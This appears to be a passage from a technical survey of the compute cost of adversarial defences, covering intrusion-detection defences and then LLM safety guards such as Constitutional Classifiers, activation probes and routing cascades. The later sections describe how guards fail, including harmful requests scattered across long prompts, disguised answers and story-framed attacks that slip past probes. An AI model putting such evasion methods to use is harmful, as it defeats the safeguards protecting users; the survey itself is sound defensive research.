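The cascade reduced the work done by the later stages, as its designers intended. About 76.5 per cent of inputs exited after the vote, which cut the number of Mahalanobis calculations by the same proportion, and only 9 per cent reached the final stage. Accuracy stayed at 84.9 per cent. But throughput fell by 19 per cent, from 6,172 inputs per second when every stage ran on every input to 4,989 with the cascade.

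Olukola and Rahimi attribute the loss to the routing logic and suggest that the cascade could still suit systems where matrix operations take up most of the computation. There was so little to gain here because every input goes through all six models before the first exit. With 77 features, a Mahalanobis distance takes about 6,000 multiplications. The small neural network takes about 13,000, and the other five models add more.

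The throughput figures also give a lower limit for the time spent on routing. The time per input rose from 0.162 to 0.200 milliseconds even though the cascade skipped some calculations, so routing must have added at least 0.038 milliseconds, nearly a quarter of the original processing time. Some of that time may come from splitting batches. A program can calculate the distance for a whole batch in one operation, whereas a cascade has to sort the inputs into groups and process each group separately.

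Letting inputs exit earlier could save much more computation. Suppose two of the six models ran first, and the same 76.5 per cent of inputs exited as soon as those two agreed with high confidence. The average input would then need 2 + 0.235 × 4 = 2.94 model runs instead of 6. The random forest, with its 100 trees, would be a good candidate for the second group. Two models give a weaker measure of disagreement than six, so the team would have to check that accuracy didn't fall.

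A high exit rate can also mean that the gate is missing attacks. The test set contained 2,000 clean inputs and 3,500 adversarial ones, and the system labels every input that leaves after the vote as clean. If the routing figures come from this set, as the matching accuracy figures suggest, at least 63 per cent of the adversarial inputs left at the first exit. In a separate test, the detector caught 2.4 per cent of FGSM attacks and 1.8 per cent of attacks from one version of PGD. Olukola and Rahimi had tuned it to flag 10 per cent of clean inputs, and flagging one input in ten at random would have caught more of these attacks. Few of the missed attacks succeeded, mainly because the classifiers still labelled most of these inputs correctly.

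### AFP and the rare intervention

Adaptive feature poisoning (AFP) runs its expensive layer so rarely that the layer adds little to the total compute cost. *Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS* (Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini, 2025) presents AFP as a defence against attackers who can't see inside an intrusion detector but learn from how it responds. AFP monitors signals such as response time and processor use for sudden changes. When it detects one, it compares recent traffic with normal traffic and adds random noise to the features that have changed most. The noise is meant to make the detector's responses less useful to the attacker.

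In a test on 1,314,720 flows (records of network connections), AFP intervened on 100, or less than 0.01 per cent. Running time rose from 4.44 to 4.70 seconds in one attack scenario and from 9.29 to 9.54 seconds in another, increases of about 6 and 3 per cent. Even if each intervention took as long as 100 baseline passes, interventions at this rate would add less than 1 per cent. Most of the measured increase must therefore come from the monitoring, which acts as the gate, or from variation between runs. In a third scenario, with only 100 flows, the defended system ran 0.77 per cent faster, which Ennaji and colleagues attribute to measurement noise.

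The low overhead is believable, but the evidence of protection is not. Attack recall is the share of attack flows that the detector identifies.

| Attack | Accuracy, before → after AFP | Attack recall, before → after AFP |
|---|---|---|
| Silent probing | 85.2 → 89.1% | 18 → 3% |
| Transfer from a substitute model | 25.5 → 61.5% | 95 → 42% |
| Decision boundary | 17.0 → 90.0% | 10 → 1% |

Accuracy rose in all three scenarios even though the detector found fewer attacks, which can happen because benign flows greatly outnumber attacks. The data contain 143,849 attack flows, so a detector that labelled everything benign would score 89.06 per cent, the same accuracy that Ennaji and colleagues report for silent probing with AFP. An intrusion detector that misses 97 per cent of attacks is of little use, but they interpret the result as improved robustness.

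The overhead and protection figures probably come from different settings. Changing 100 flows can directly change at most 100 answers, but the accuracy gain under silent probing amounts to about 50,000 more correct answers. The altered responses might have led the attacker to send different traffic. However, Ennaji and colleagues also mention a more aggressive, always-on setting that pushes attack flows into the benign class, and the table shows this pattern. For the version that intervened on 100 flows, they report 99.25 per cent accuracy and 97 per cent attack recall, the same as for the undefended detector when it wasn't under attack.

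The description of the algorithm is also ambiguous on this point. As described, the algorithm adds a small amount of noise to every flow even when the monitor finds no change, which doesn't fit an intervention rate of 0.01 per cent. Until a test measures running time and attack recall in the same setting, the 3 to 6 per cent is best treated as an estimate of the overhead of monitoring the traffic.

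## Choosing one defence for each input

The alternative to a gate is a selector, which keeps several defences ready and runs one of them on every input. If the selector takes s baseline passes and the chosen defence takes c passes on average, including classification, then

overhead ratio = s + c

Many candidate defences are the same network trained in different ways, so c is 1 and the ratio is 1 + s. This ratio doesn't rise when more inputs are attacks, as the compute of a gated defence does. But no later layer of defence corrects a bad choice.

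### The oracle as a yardstick

Researchers usually judge a selector against an oracle, which tries every defence on an input and keeps the best result. The idea comes from algorithm selection, in which a program picks one of several solvers for a hard problem. *The Algorithm Selection Competitions 2015 and 2017* (2018) defines the oracle as making perfect choices "without any overhead" and pairs it with the best single algorithm, used on every problem. The distance between the two is the most that selection can gain, and a selector's score is the share of it that the selector achieves:

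gap closed = (selector − best fixed defence) ÷ (oracle − best fixed defence)

This is a good measure of accuracy, but the oracle is a poor baseline for compute because nobody could deploy it, however much compute they had. A program can often check a solver's answer, so running every solver finds the best one. But nine defences may return several different labels for the same input, and only someone who already knows the correct label can tell which defence did best.

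Its running time also grows with the number of candidates. Suppose each defence takes one pass and the selector takes 0.4.

| Candidates | Oracle | Selector and one defence | Saving against the oracle | Overhead ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 passes | 1.4 passes | 72% | 1.4x |
| 10 | 10 passes | 1.4 passes | 86% | 1.4x |
| 20 | 20 passes | 1.4 passes | 93% | 1.4x |

Adding ten useless defences to a pool of ten would raise the reported saving from 86 to 93 per cent without making the system any faster. Using one fixed defence for every input, without a selector, saves 90 per cent compared with an oracle with ten candidates.

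### DYNAMITE

DYNAMITE, the selector for intrusion detection that Chen and colleagues built, chooses among four kinds of adversarial training, two kinds of distillation (training a network to imitate another's outputs), two methods that add random noise, and feature squeezing. They trained the selector in four steps:

1. They applied six attacks at four strengths to the test portion of each data set.
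2. They ran all nine defences on the inputs attacked at one strength, 0.1, and labelled each input with the defence that handled it best.
3. They trained XGBoost to predict that label from the input's features.
4. They tested it on the other three strengths: 0.01, 0.2 and 0.3.

One data set, UNSW-NB15, has 278,000 records of real traffic and synthetic attacks. The other, WUSTL-IIoT, has a million records from an industrial test network. The table gives the macro F1 score averaged over the six attacks and the reported time per input.

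| | UNSW-NB15 | WUSTL-IIoT |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 38.1% | 32.3% |
| Random defence | 61.6% | 49.9% |
| Best fixed defence | 69.6%, 2.20 ms | 58.5%, 2.21 ms |
| DYNAMITE | 77.5%, 0.84 ms | 66.7%, 0.67 ms |
| Oracle | 79.2%, 22.08 ms | 75.2%, 24.28 ms |
| Gap closed | 82% | 49% |

On UNSW-NB15, DYNAMITE cut computation time by 96.2 per cent and scored 1.7 points below the oracle. On WUSTL-IIoT, it cut computation time by 97.3 per cent but scored 8.5 points below the oracle. Against the AutoPGD attack on WUSTL-IIoT, DYNAMITE scored 56.5 per cent, lower than the best fixed defence at 58.2 per cent.

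DYNAMITE's times are very unlikely to include running the selected defence, because a single fixed defence takes more than twice as long. Chen and colleagues describe the figures as the time for "defense selection", so a fair total should probably add the time for one defence, which gives about 3.0 milliseconds on UNSW-NB15. That lowers the time saved against the oracle to 86 per cent.

The DYNAMITE paper gives no time for the undefended network. The best fixed defence on UNSW-NB15 is adversarial training, which takes about 2.2 milliseconds and should run at about the same speed as the undefended network. If it does, DYNAMITE has an overhead ratio of roughly 1.4x, which would be a good result for a gain of eight points over the best fixed defence. This ratio would also be more useful to report than the 96.2 per cent figure.

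The accuracy figures are probably optimistic. Every attack type in the test also appeared in training, and the selector was trained and tested on the same network records, altered by different amounts. It could partly have memorised which defence suits which record. The score is also a weighted average of the individual defences' F1 scores, which can differ from the F1 score of the system's combined answers.

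### SAGE

*SAGE* (Chen, Gungor and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to ten defences, nine attacks and four data sets. Its main addition is active learning, in which a program chooses the training examples worth labelling. Labelling takes a lot of compute because finding the best defence for one input means running all ten. Labelling 100,000 inputs therefore takes a million runs, while labelling 1 per cent of them takes 10,000.

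SAGE first trains a small random forest on a tenth of the inputs and uses it to score the rest:

S = S_c − S_d

S_c is the forest's uncertainty about which defence is best. S_d measures how evenly an input lies between clusters of similar inputs. SAGE labels the inputs with the highest scores, skipping those too close to ones it has already picked, and trains the final selector on them. Because the formula subtracts S_d, it favours inputs that clearly belong to one cluster, although Chen and colleagues say that it favours sparsely represented inputs.

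The best share of labelled data was 1 per cent on WUSTL-IIoT, 10 per cent on Edge-IIoTset and 50 per cent on the other two sets. The team had already labelled all the data for the experiment, but a later user could save work by labelling less. This saving applies only to training and doesn't affect the time per input in use.

| Data | Best fixed defence | SAGE | Oracle | Points below the oracle | Gap closed |
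|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNSW-NB15 | 76.2% | 85.0% | 93.4% | 8.4 | 51% |
| WUSTL-IIoT | 59.5% | 61.4% | 83.3% | 21.9 | 8% |
| X-IIoTID | 80.3% | 84.9% | 95.9% | 11.0 | 29% |
| Edge-IIoTset | 79.7% | 82.6% | 86.5% | 3.8 | 44% |

The 3.8 per cent gap in the abstract is the smallest of the four. Part of the apparent decline since DYNAMITE comes from a stricter oracle, because SAGE's oracle picks the best defence for each input rather than for each attacked data set. The oracle's score on UNSW-NB15 under the same attack, the basic iterative method (which repeats the FGSM step), rose from 81.8 to 95.1 per cent, though the tenth defence may also have contributed.

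The abstract also reports an average F1 improvement of 201 per cent over existing defences, which is the mean of the relative gains against nine attacks on WUSTL-IIoT. Against DeepFool, the score rose from 2.1 to 40.5 per cent, and this relative gain of 1,800 per cent contributes 200 of the 201 points. The mean score across the nine attacks rose by 1.9 points, and SAGE did worse than the fixed defence against five of them. A simpler selector, which looks up similar inputs in the training data, came within three points of SAGE on every data set and took slightly less time.

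SAGE's reported speedup of up to 29x compares its selection time of 0.92 milliseconds with the oracle's 26.70 milliseconds on WUSTL-IIoT. This comparison has the same problem as DYNAMITE's, since one fixed defence takes 2.43 milliseconds. Adding that to the selection time gives 3.35 milliseconds and a speedup of 8x, less than the 11x from the fixed defence alone. The best fixed defences in this study change only the training, so they should run at about the speed of the undefended network. If they do, SAGE's overhead ratio is again about 1.4x on all four data sets.

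### Random rotation

A system can also choose its defence at random, which needs no trained selector and makes the choice harder to predict. *HybridMTD* (Tahayori, Saad and colleagues, 2025) uses a pool of ten neural networks. For each input, the system draws one of the 210 possible groups of four networks and takes a majority vote, breaking ties at random.

If the ten networks are the same size, this takes four passes per input and ten times the training compute and memory of a single network. Drawing only one network for each input would cut inference to one pass but would not reduce training compute or memory. Tahayori and colleagues acknowledge the extra computation but do not measure it.

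They compared the vote with a single random network and with one fixed network. Against JSMA, an attack that changes the most influential pixels, accuracy on handwritten digits was 94.9 per cent with the vote, 74.6 with a random network and 0.3 with the fixed one. On network traffic, when the attacker worked with substitute models, accuracy was 99.8 per cent with the vote, 43.1 with a random network and 19.6 with the fixed one.

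The traffic figures for the vote and the random network are inconsistent. If a randomly drawn network is right 43 per cent of the time, about four of the ten are right on an average input. A random group of four would then contain no correct network at least 5 per cent of the time, so the vote could not reach 99.8 per cent. The two versions also have identical clean accuracy on all four data sets, which would be a strange coincidence. The single-network version may have used one draw for the whole test or faced different inputs. Until that is clear, the results are weak evidence that four passes protect so much better than one.

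The attacker in these tests also targeted only four networks, even when he knew all ten. Attacking the whole pool would be a more natural response to random selection, but Tahayori and colleagues leave such stronger attackers to future work.

### The cost of mimic defence

Mimic defence, which began as a way to protect computer systems in general, rotates its models on a schedule. *An Input-Aware Mimic Defense Theory and its Practice* (Fu, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) describes a pool of many executors that do the same job but are built differently. For machine learning, an executor can be a classifier. A scheduler puts n executors online, every input goes to all n, and an arbiter combines their answers by a vote. From time to time, the scheduler replaces some executors and takes the old ones offline for cleaning.

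Fu and colleagues divide the cost into four terms, for training, running, switching and cleaning. The example assumes a pool of ten models, each of which takes 100 GPU-hours to train. Five models run at a time for 1,000 hours, each on one GPU. Switches happen every 24 hours, and each takes 0.5 GPU-hours plus 0.1 for every running model. Each of the 20 cleanings takes 2 GPU-hours.

| Term | Formula | GPU-hours in the example |
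|---|---|---|
| Heterogeneity: building the pool | N × cost per model | 1,000 |
| Switching: replacing running models | t × (a + n × b) ÷ T | 42 |
| Redundancy: running n models at once | t × n × running cost | 5,000 |
| Cleaning: repairing models taken offline | k × cost per cleaning | 40 |

N is the size of the pool, t the total time, T the time between switches and k the number of cleanings. Each switch uses a fixed amount of compute, a, plus an amount b for each running model. (Fu and colleagues swap these two labels in their text, but their explanation fits this reading.) The total is 6,082 GPU-hours. One undefended model would take 1,100 GPU-hours, so the overhead ratio is about 5.5x.

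Rotation can't remove the heterogeneity term, because it needs a pool of different models. It can't remove the redundancy term either, because n models have to run regardless of which ones are selected. Changing the schedule mainly affects switching, and doubling the interval to 48 hours would save only 21 GPU-hours. Running three models instead of five would save about 2,000 GPU-hours. Running only one would remove the redundancy, but there would no longer be a vote.

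A good schedule can still save compute indirectly by making a smaller group of models as safe as a larger one. Fu and colleagues' scheduler looks for models that share few weaknesses with each other and with the previous group. In simulations, five models chosen this way allowed about as many successful attacks as seven chosen by an older method, which would cut the redundancy term by 29 per cent. However, the simulations represented weaknesses as random circles on a plane, and results varied widely between runs. Their test on real classifiers used poisoned training data and covered only a single moment, so it doesn't show how rotation affects evasion attacks.

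### Building defences in order

In *Mitigating Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks via Denoising and Compression*, Mahfuz, Sahay and El Gamal (2021) proposed an early version of the same idea for a defender who may run out of compute during training. The defender builds the defences in an order that leaves a usable set whenever training stops. At test time, the system picks one of them at random, or none.

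The defences in the repertoire share components. One autoencoder removes adversarial noise, another compresses the image, and smaller classifiers can work directly on the compressed versions. One possible training order starts with the original classifier and then the denoiser, which gives two options, classifying the image with or without denoising. Adding a classifier for the denoiser's compressed output gives a third. Adding the second autoencoder and its own classifier gives two more: compression alone, and denoising followed by compression. These five trained components provide five options, and each input needs only the components used by the option chosen for it.

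Compression also made classifiers up to 42 per cent faster to train. If a full-size classifier already exists, the defender can retrain just its first layer and reuse the rest.

Choosing one defence for each input helps because the attacker doesn't know which one the system will use. On CIFAR-10, a C&W attack built against the denoiser cut accuracy to 7.4 per cent when the system used the denoiser, but accuracy stayed between 80.6 and 89.8 per cent with the other four options. Choosing among all five with equal probability would give an average accuracy of about 69 per cent. Mahfuz and colleagues also attacked several defences at once on images of clothing and found that this weakened the attack, but they simply averaged the gradients. A better method might find images that defeat more of the defences.

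### When selection beats gating

According to *Automated Algorithm Selection* (2018), selection can be expected to bring large gains if the candidates have different strengths and informative features take little compute. A team can check whether its defences have different strengths before building a selector, by measuring how far the best fixed defence falls below the oracle. If the gap is two points, even a perfect selector gains only two points, and using the fixed defence for every input is simpler.

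Selection suits candidates that each take about one pass. Gating suits a single strong defence that takes many passes, such as a diffusion purifier, because selecting the purifier often would use a lot of compute. Between these cases, the better choice depends on the escalation rate. With a selector at 1.4x, and a gate of 0.1 passes in front of a four-pass layer, selection uses less compute once more than 7.5 per cent of inputs escalate. A service with few attacks and a good gate would stay below that rate, but one under constant attack might not.

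A gate could also work with the selector, sending it only suspicious inputs and passing those it judges clean to the undefended model. Any attack the gate missed would then get no defence.

### Unseen attacks and memory

A selector learns which defence works against the attacks in its training data. Chen and colleagues tested SAGE on new attacks by withholding up to three from its training. The table compares two of the results with the scores for no defence and for a random defence.

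| Withheld attack | Data | In training | Withheld | No defence | Random defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaFA | Edge-IIoTset | 70.5% | 31.1% | 30.0% | 41.6% |
| DeepFool | WUSTL-IIoT | 36.2% | 1.0% | 1.4% | 3.4% |

In both cases the selector's choices were worse than random and left the system about as vulnerable as with no defence. Chen and colleagues stress that the average over all nine attacks fell by only 1.2 to 5.5 points when three attacks were withheld from training. But that average includes at least six attacks that the selector had trained on, so it is weak evidence of how the selector handles new ones. On WUSTL-IIoT even the average fell below that of the best fixed defence, although the team had chosen that defence using all nine attacks.

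This failure is hard to notice in operation because the selector still returns a choice and the compute stays the same. By contrast, a new attack that triggers a gate raises the escalation rate. A team therefore needs a regular supply of correctly labelled inputs to check the selector's choices. The team could also use the best fixed defence whenever the selector's confidence score is low, but the score can be high for a wrong choice when the attack was not in the training data.

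DYNAMITE runs only one of its nine defences on each input, but keeping them all ready takes about eight times the memory of the undefended model. Seven of the defences need their own trained network, and the other two alter the input to the original network. Loading networks on demand would save memory but increase latency. Reading a 100-megabyte network from storage at 500 megabytes a second takes 200 milliseconds, about 90 times as long as one of these defences takes to run.

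A smaller pool of defences saves memory and sometimes improves accuracy. *SATzilla* (2011), which describes a selector for programs that solve logic problems, notes that dropping a candidate can improve results because an imperfect selector then has one fewer wrong option to pick. A team could remove one defence at a time, retrain the selector, and keep the smallest pool whose loss of robust accuracy is within the test's margin of error.

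## Scheduling the safeguards of large language models

Attackers can use ordinary language to attack large language models. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give help its developer trained it to refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material the model processes, such as a web page or an email, and it can make the model act against the user's wishes. Developers screen for these attacks with guards, which are classifiers that examine the prompt, the answer or both. Guards raise the same scheduling problem as other detectors, except that a guard may itself be a large language model.

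### Why the cost depends on tokens

A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. A forward pass takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so the compute a guard adds depends on its size and on how much text it processes:

overhead ratio ≈ 1 + (guard parameters × guard tokens) ÷ (model parameters × model tokens)

A guard a tenth the size of the model adds about 10 per cent to the compute if it processes the whole conversation. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that a guard as capable as the model could double the compute.

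Most chat services display an answer while the model is still generating it, so the guard has to check the answer repeatedly. Suppose a prompt has 19,000 tokens and the guard checks a 600-token answer after every 100 tokens. If the guard started from the beginning each time, it would process about 116,000 tokens, but if it stored its earlier calculations, it would process each token once, or 19,600 in total. Low overhead figures for guards usually assume this caching.

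### The first Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published its first system of this kind in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). The researchers wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden topics, and had a language model generate training examples from it. They used the examples to train two guards that are always on. One checks the prompt, and the other estimates after every token of the answer the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If that estimate exceeds a threshold, the system stops the answer.

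The system added 23.7 per cent to the inference cost of an unguarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), an overhead ratio of about 1.24x. Both guards were versions of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model. Sharma and colleagues calculated the overhead by multiplying the average token counts of 1,000 real conversations (19,323 input and 607 output) by Anthropic's public prices for each model. The result is a ratio of prices, which may differ from the ratio of compute.

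About 97 per cent of the tokens that the guards process are in the prompt, so the input guard accounts for nearly all the added compute. The output guard still seems worth keeping. On a sample of attacks from tests of an earlier prototype, the attack success rate was about 14 per cent without guards, 2 per cent with the input guard and 0.5 per cent with both. But nobody adapted the attacks to each version, so this is weaker evidence than a full ablation.

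Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points over the same model without guards, or about 19 extra refusals in the 5,000 test conversations. The increase depends on how much the constitution forbids, and this one covered only chemical weapons. With the prototype's constitution, which also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the same method gave a refusal rate of about 1.74 per cent.

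The best-known security result comes from the prototype, whose guards were versions of the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack it and estimate that the participants spent about 4,700 hours trying. They were looking for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on nearly all questions in a field. Nobody got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. But the prototype refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic, which would make it unusable. The version with 1.24x overhead faced only automated attacks, and Anthropic reports that it cut their success rate from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent. Anthropic also mentions that someone found a universal jailbreak during a bug bounty programme.

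### From two guards to a cascade

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) starts from two weaknesses in this design. An attacker could scatter a harmful request across a long, innocent-looking prompt, or have the model disguise its answer so that it made sense only to someone who had seen the prompt. An output guard that sees only the answer can miss the harmful content. Such attacks also make the model less useful to the attacker. On a set of difficult science questions, one attack cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74 per cent to 32 per cent, and another cut it to 49 per cent.

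Cunningham and colleagues first replaced both guards with an exchange classifier, which checks the answer together with the prompt. This roughly halved the rate at which testers found serious vulnerabilities but took 50 per cent more compute than the two separate guards, because a Haiku-sized model now processed the answers as well.

They then put a smaller guard, about a third the size, in front of the larger one. It screens every conversation and escalates about 10 per cent to the larger guard. Many false positives are acceptable at this stage because a wrongly escalated conversation only uses extra compute. The user gets a refusal only if the larger guard also flags the conversation.

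This cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier, but scheduling accounts for only part of the reduction. Switching to a newer large guard with a more efficient pipeline had already cut compute by a factor of three, so the cascade itself contributed a factor of about 1.8. The first stage took around 77 per cent of the remaining compute, as expected for a gate a third the size of the main guard at a 10 per cent escalation rate. Escalating fewer conversations would therefore have saved little, and the obvious next step was a gate that used less compute.

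### Using the model's own activations

An activation probe is a very small classifier that, like the image detectors that read a classifier's activations, works from numbers the protected model has already computed. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

p(harmful) = σ(w·a + b)

Here a is the list of activations at one token, w the weights, b a constant and σ the function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

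Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the saving in compute with Google's open Gemma 3 models. A probe on all layers of the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 operations per token. Running the 4-billion-parameter version as a separate guard would need about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

Training the probe is harder than running it. The training data label a whole conversation as harmful or harmless, but the probe has to give a score after every token. A harmful conversation may begin with several harmless sentences, and ordinary training would penalise the probe for scoring them as harmless. Cunningham and colleagues made two changes:

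- They averaged the scores over 16 tokens, so that a single odd word can't trigger the probe.
- They gave most weight in training to the places where the probe was most confident of harm. Harmless openings then hardly count, while a confident false alarm in a harmless conversation carries a large penalty.

In use, the probe keeps a running average, which requires storing only one number between tokens.

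The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 saved attack conversations. It let through fewer attacks than the small guard from the cascade and almost as few as the large one, but it flagged more harmless scientific questions than either guard. Combining its score with the large guard's worked better than using either alone, partly because the two made different mistakes. In this test, a cascade of the probe and the large guard stopped more attacks than the large guard alone and used a hundredth of the compute. However, the attacks were made on earlier systems, and nobody had designed them to fool a probe.

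### The 40-fold saving and what it is measured against

The final system runs the probe on every conversation with Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the probe's score exceeds a threshold, a guard built from Claude Haiku 4.5 checks the conversation. The final score is a weighted average of the probe's score (55 per cent) and the guard's score (45 per cent).

In December 2025, Anthropic ran the system in shadow mode, which means that it scored real traffic without blocking anything. The probe escalated about 5.5 per cent of traffic, and the system would have refused 0.05 per cent. Fewer than one in a hundred escalated conversations would therefore have ended in a refusal. (Anthropic describes the 0.05 per cent as refusals of harmless queries, but the paper counts all queries, so the false positive rate may be slightly lower.)

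The table compares the four designs. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight test questions, each with at least half the detail a model without safeguards would give.

| Design | Compute for the guards | High-risk vulnerabilities | Refusals in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output guards | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
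| Small guard, then large guard | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then large guard | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The headline 40-fold reduction in compute is for the last design compared with the exchange classifier, which used the most compute of the four designs. Compared with the separate guards, the reduction is about 29-fold. The conference abstract of *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports a 5.4-fold reduction because it describes the cascade without the probe as the production system.

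The compute column leaves out the model itself, so none of these figures is an overhead ratio. Anthropic reports that the final system would add about 1 per cent extra compute if applied to the traffic of Claude Opus 4.0, an overhead ratio of roughly 1.01x. Sonnet 4.5, the model in the shadow test, takes less compute to run than Opus 4.0, so the same guard would probably add a larger percentage to it. Anthropic doesn't publish that percentage, the absolute compute or the added latency.

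If the separate guards add 23.7 per cent to the model's compute, as they did in the 2025 system, the exchange classifier adds about 36 per cent and the final system 0.8 per cent. By this rough conversion, total compute falls by about a quarter, from 1.36 to 1.01 times that of the model alone. The guards use 40 times less compute, but the total falls much less because the model always used most of it.

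Anthropic reports that the refusal rate fell by 87 per cent, from 0.38 to 0.05 per cent, but the size of the drop depends on the baseline. The 0.38 per cent figure is an increase over the model without guards, measured on 5,000 conversations with a chemical-weapons constitution. Compared with the separate guards in the same study, whose rate was 0.073 per cent, the drop is about 32 per cent. The final system also refuses slightly more than the two designs before it, so the last reduction in compute came with a small loss for ordinary users.

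The security result is encouraging but statistically weak. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. If the system were as vulnerable as the earlier cascade, 198,000 attempts would still find at most one vulnerability about 48 per cent of the time. Even if it were as vulnerable as the separate guards, this would happen about 12 per cent of the time. The attempts were also not independent, and the test questions and payments changed during the programme. The results support the claim that the probe saved a great deal of compute without an obvious loss of protection, but they don't show that it made the system safer.

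Whether testers find a universal jailbreak also depends on who they are. Nobody in the bounty programme found one for the cascade without the probe, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

### Probes and two-tier monitors at Google and OpenAI

Google DeepMind uses activation probes in production to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár and colleagues describe the experiments behind them, in which probes monitored prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their cascade accepts prompts with a probe score below a lower threshold, flags those above an upper threshold, and sends only the uncertain ones in between to a language model. An obvious attack therefore needs no second check, whereas Anthropic's system runs the larger guard on every conversation above its single threshold.

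The probe used over 10,000 times less compute than a language model guard. When it sent about 8 per cent of prompts on to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination made fewer weighted errors than either alone, though the margins of error were wide. Kramár and colleagues report that such a cascade can outperform Flash with roughly a fiftieth of its inference compute. If all prompts were the same length, sending 8 per cent to Flash would take about a twelfth of the compute needed to send them all. The 8 per cent and the fiftieth may come from different thresholds, or the prompts sent to Flash may have been shorter than average. Escalation rates for language models should count tokens as well as prompts, because one escalated codebase can need more compute than thousands of short questions.

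Long prompts also caused the most serious failure. A linear probe that averages its scores over the whole prompt missed 99 per cent of attacks placed in very long prompts, because the harmless text diluted the signal. The selected probe takes the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens, weighted by learned importance, and missed only 3 per cent. It was trained only on short prompts, and training on long ones took 22 times as much compute.

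| Detector | Attacks missed in long prompts | Disguised attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple linear probe | 99.1% | 47.6% | 6.18% |
| Selected probe | 3.0% | 42.5% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as guard | 6.1% | 20.7% | 2.04% |

The disguised attacks are harmful requests that another language model rewrote as part of a story. The selected probe missed twice as many of these as Flash did. In a cascade, a disguised attack that scored below the lower threshold would never reach Flash. The weighted error obscures this difference because it counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. That weighting suits a service with very few attackers, but it makes the weighted error a poor measure of protection against a determined attacker. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

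OpenAI also has a two-tier system. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a fast classifier first determines whether a conversation concerns a sensitive subject such as biology, and if it does, a classifier that uses more compute checks it for harm. A topic is probably easier to recognise than a jailbreak, so the first classifier may be harder to fool. But it also escalates every biology question a student asks, so the compute the system uses depends on how popular the subject is.

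Published cost figures for these production systems are scarce. Kramár and colleagues give costs for their experiments but no overhead ratio, escalation rate or refusal rate for the deployed Gemini probes. The description of OpenAI's system includes no compute figures. Of these figures, only Anthropic's 1 per cent compares a production design with an undefended model, and it is an estimate for a model other than the one tested.

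### Choosing between a small and a large guard

A router can replace a cascade's fixed threshold with a learned decision, but it saves compute only if it decides before the defences it rejects have run. *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (Abouzaid, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests a router on prompt injections and jailbreaks, among other tasks. It chooses among three defences based on 31 features, many of which come from the defences, so all three have to run before it can choose one. The router may improve accuracy, but it doesn't save the compute of the two defences it rejects.

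*SafeRoute* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) runs only the smaller of two guards before deciding whether to run the larger one. The guards are the one-billion- and eight-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama Guard 3. After the small guard has processed a conversation, a tiny network uses its final activations to predict whether the large guard would do better. The network is trained on examples with known answers, and an example counts as hard only if the small guard gets it wrong and the large one gets it right.

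SafeRoute differs from the usual method, which escalates whenever the small guard is uncertain. The large guard may also misjudge a confusing example, in which case escalation wastes compute. Lee and colleagues used the F1 score to measure how well each method identified the hard examples. SafeRoute averaged 0.50 over six data sets, compared with 0.35 for the uncertainty method. The uncertainty method did better on one of the six, a collection of prompts from OpenAI.

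| Guards on the WildGuardMix test | F1 score for harmful content | Conversations sent to the large guard |
|---|---|---|
| Small only | 0.67 | 0% |
| Large only | 0.71 | 100% |
| Oracle | 0.81 | 5.1% |

The oracle uses the large guard only for the hard examples. It outperforms the large guard alone because the small guard is sometimes right when the large one is wrong. If the small guard takes an eighth of the large one's compute, running the small guard on everything and the large one on 5.1 per cent would take about 18 per cent as much compute as running the large guard on everything. A real router may not reach that figure. SafeRoute was roughly as accurate as the large guard alone, with less delay than the other routing methods.

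Lee and colleagues also tried giving the router information from the large guard. This improved the router's choices but made the system slower than running the large guard every time.

### SCOUT

*Send a SCOUT First* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) moves the decision to before any detector runs. Its system, SCOUT, protects against prompt injection with seven fast detectors, ranging from keyword rules to small neural networks, and a slow judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o. A call to the judge takes about 1.5 seconds, while the keyword rules take well under a millisecond.

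The preparation happens once. Every detector runs on 400 example inputs, and the system records whether it was right and how long it took. SCOUT then handles a new input in five steps:

1. It finds the ten examples whose structure is most similar to the new input, ignoring the topic. An instruction hidden in an email about holidays may resemble one hidden in an email about invoices.
2. A language model with four billion parameters examines how each detector did on those examples. It predicts whether the detector will be right this time and how long it will take.
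3. The fast detectors that should be right run in parallel and vote, with more weight for those with a better record.
4. If the agreement among them reaches a threshold, their majority decides.
5. Otherwise the input goes to GPT-4o, provided the predictor expects GPT-4o to be right. If it expects none of the fast detectors to be right, the input goes straight to GPT-4o.

SCOUT therefore combines selection with gating. Unlike DYNAMITE, which always runs exactly one defence, it can run several detectors and still escalate. Adding a detector requires only running it on the 400 examples, without retraining the predictor.

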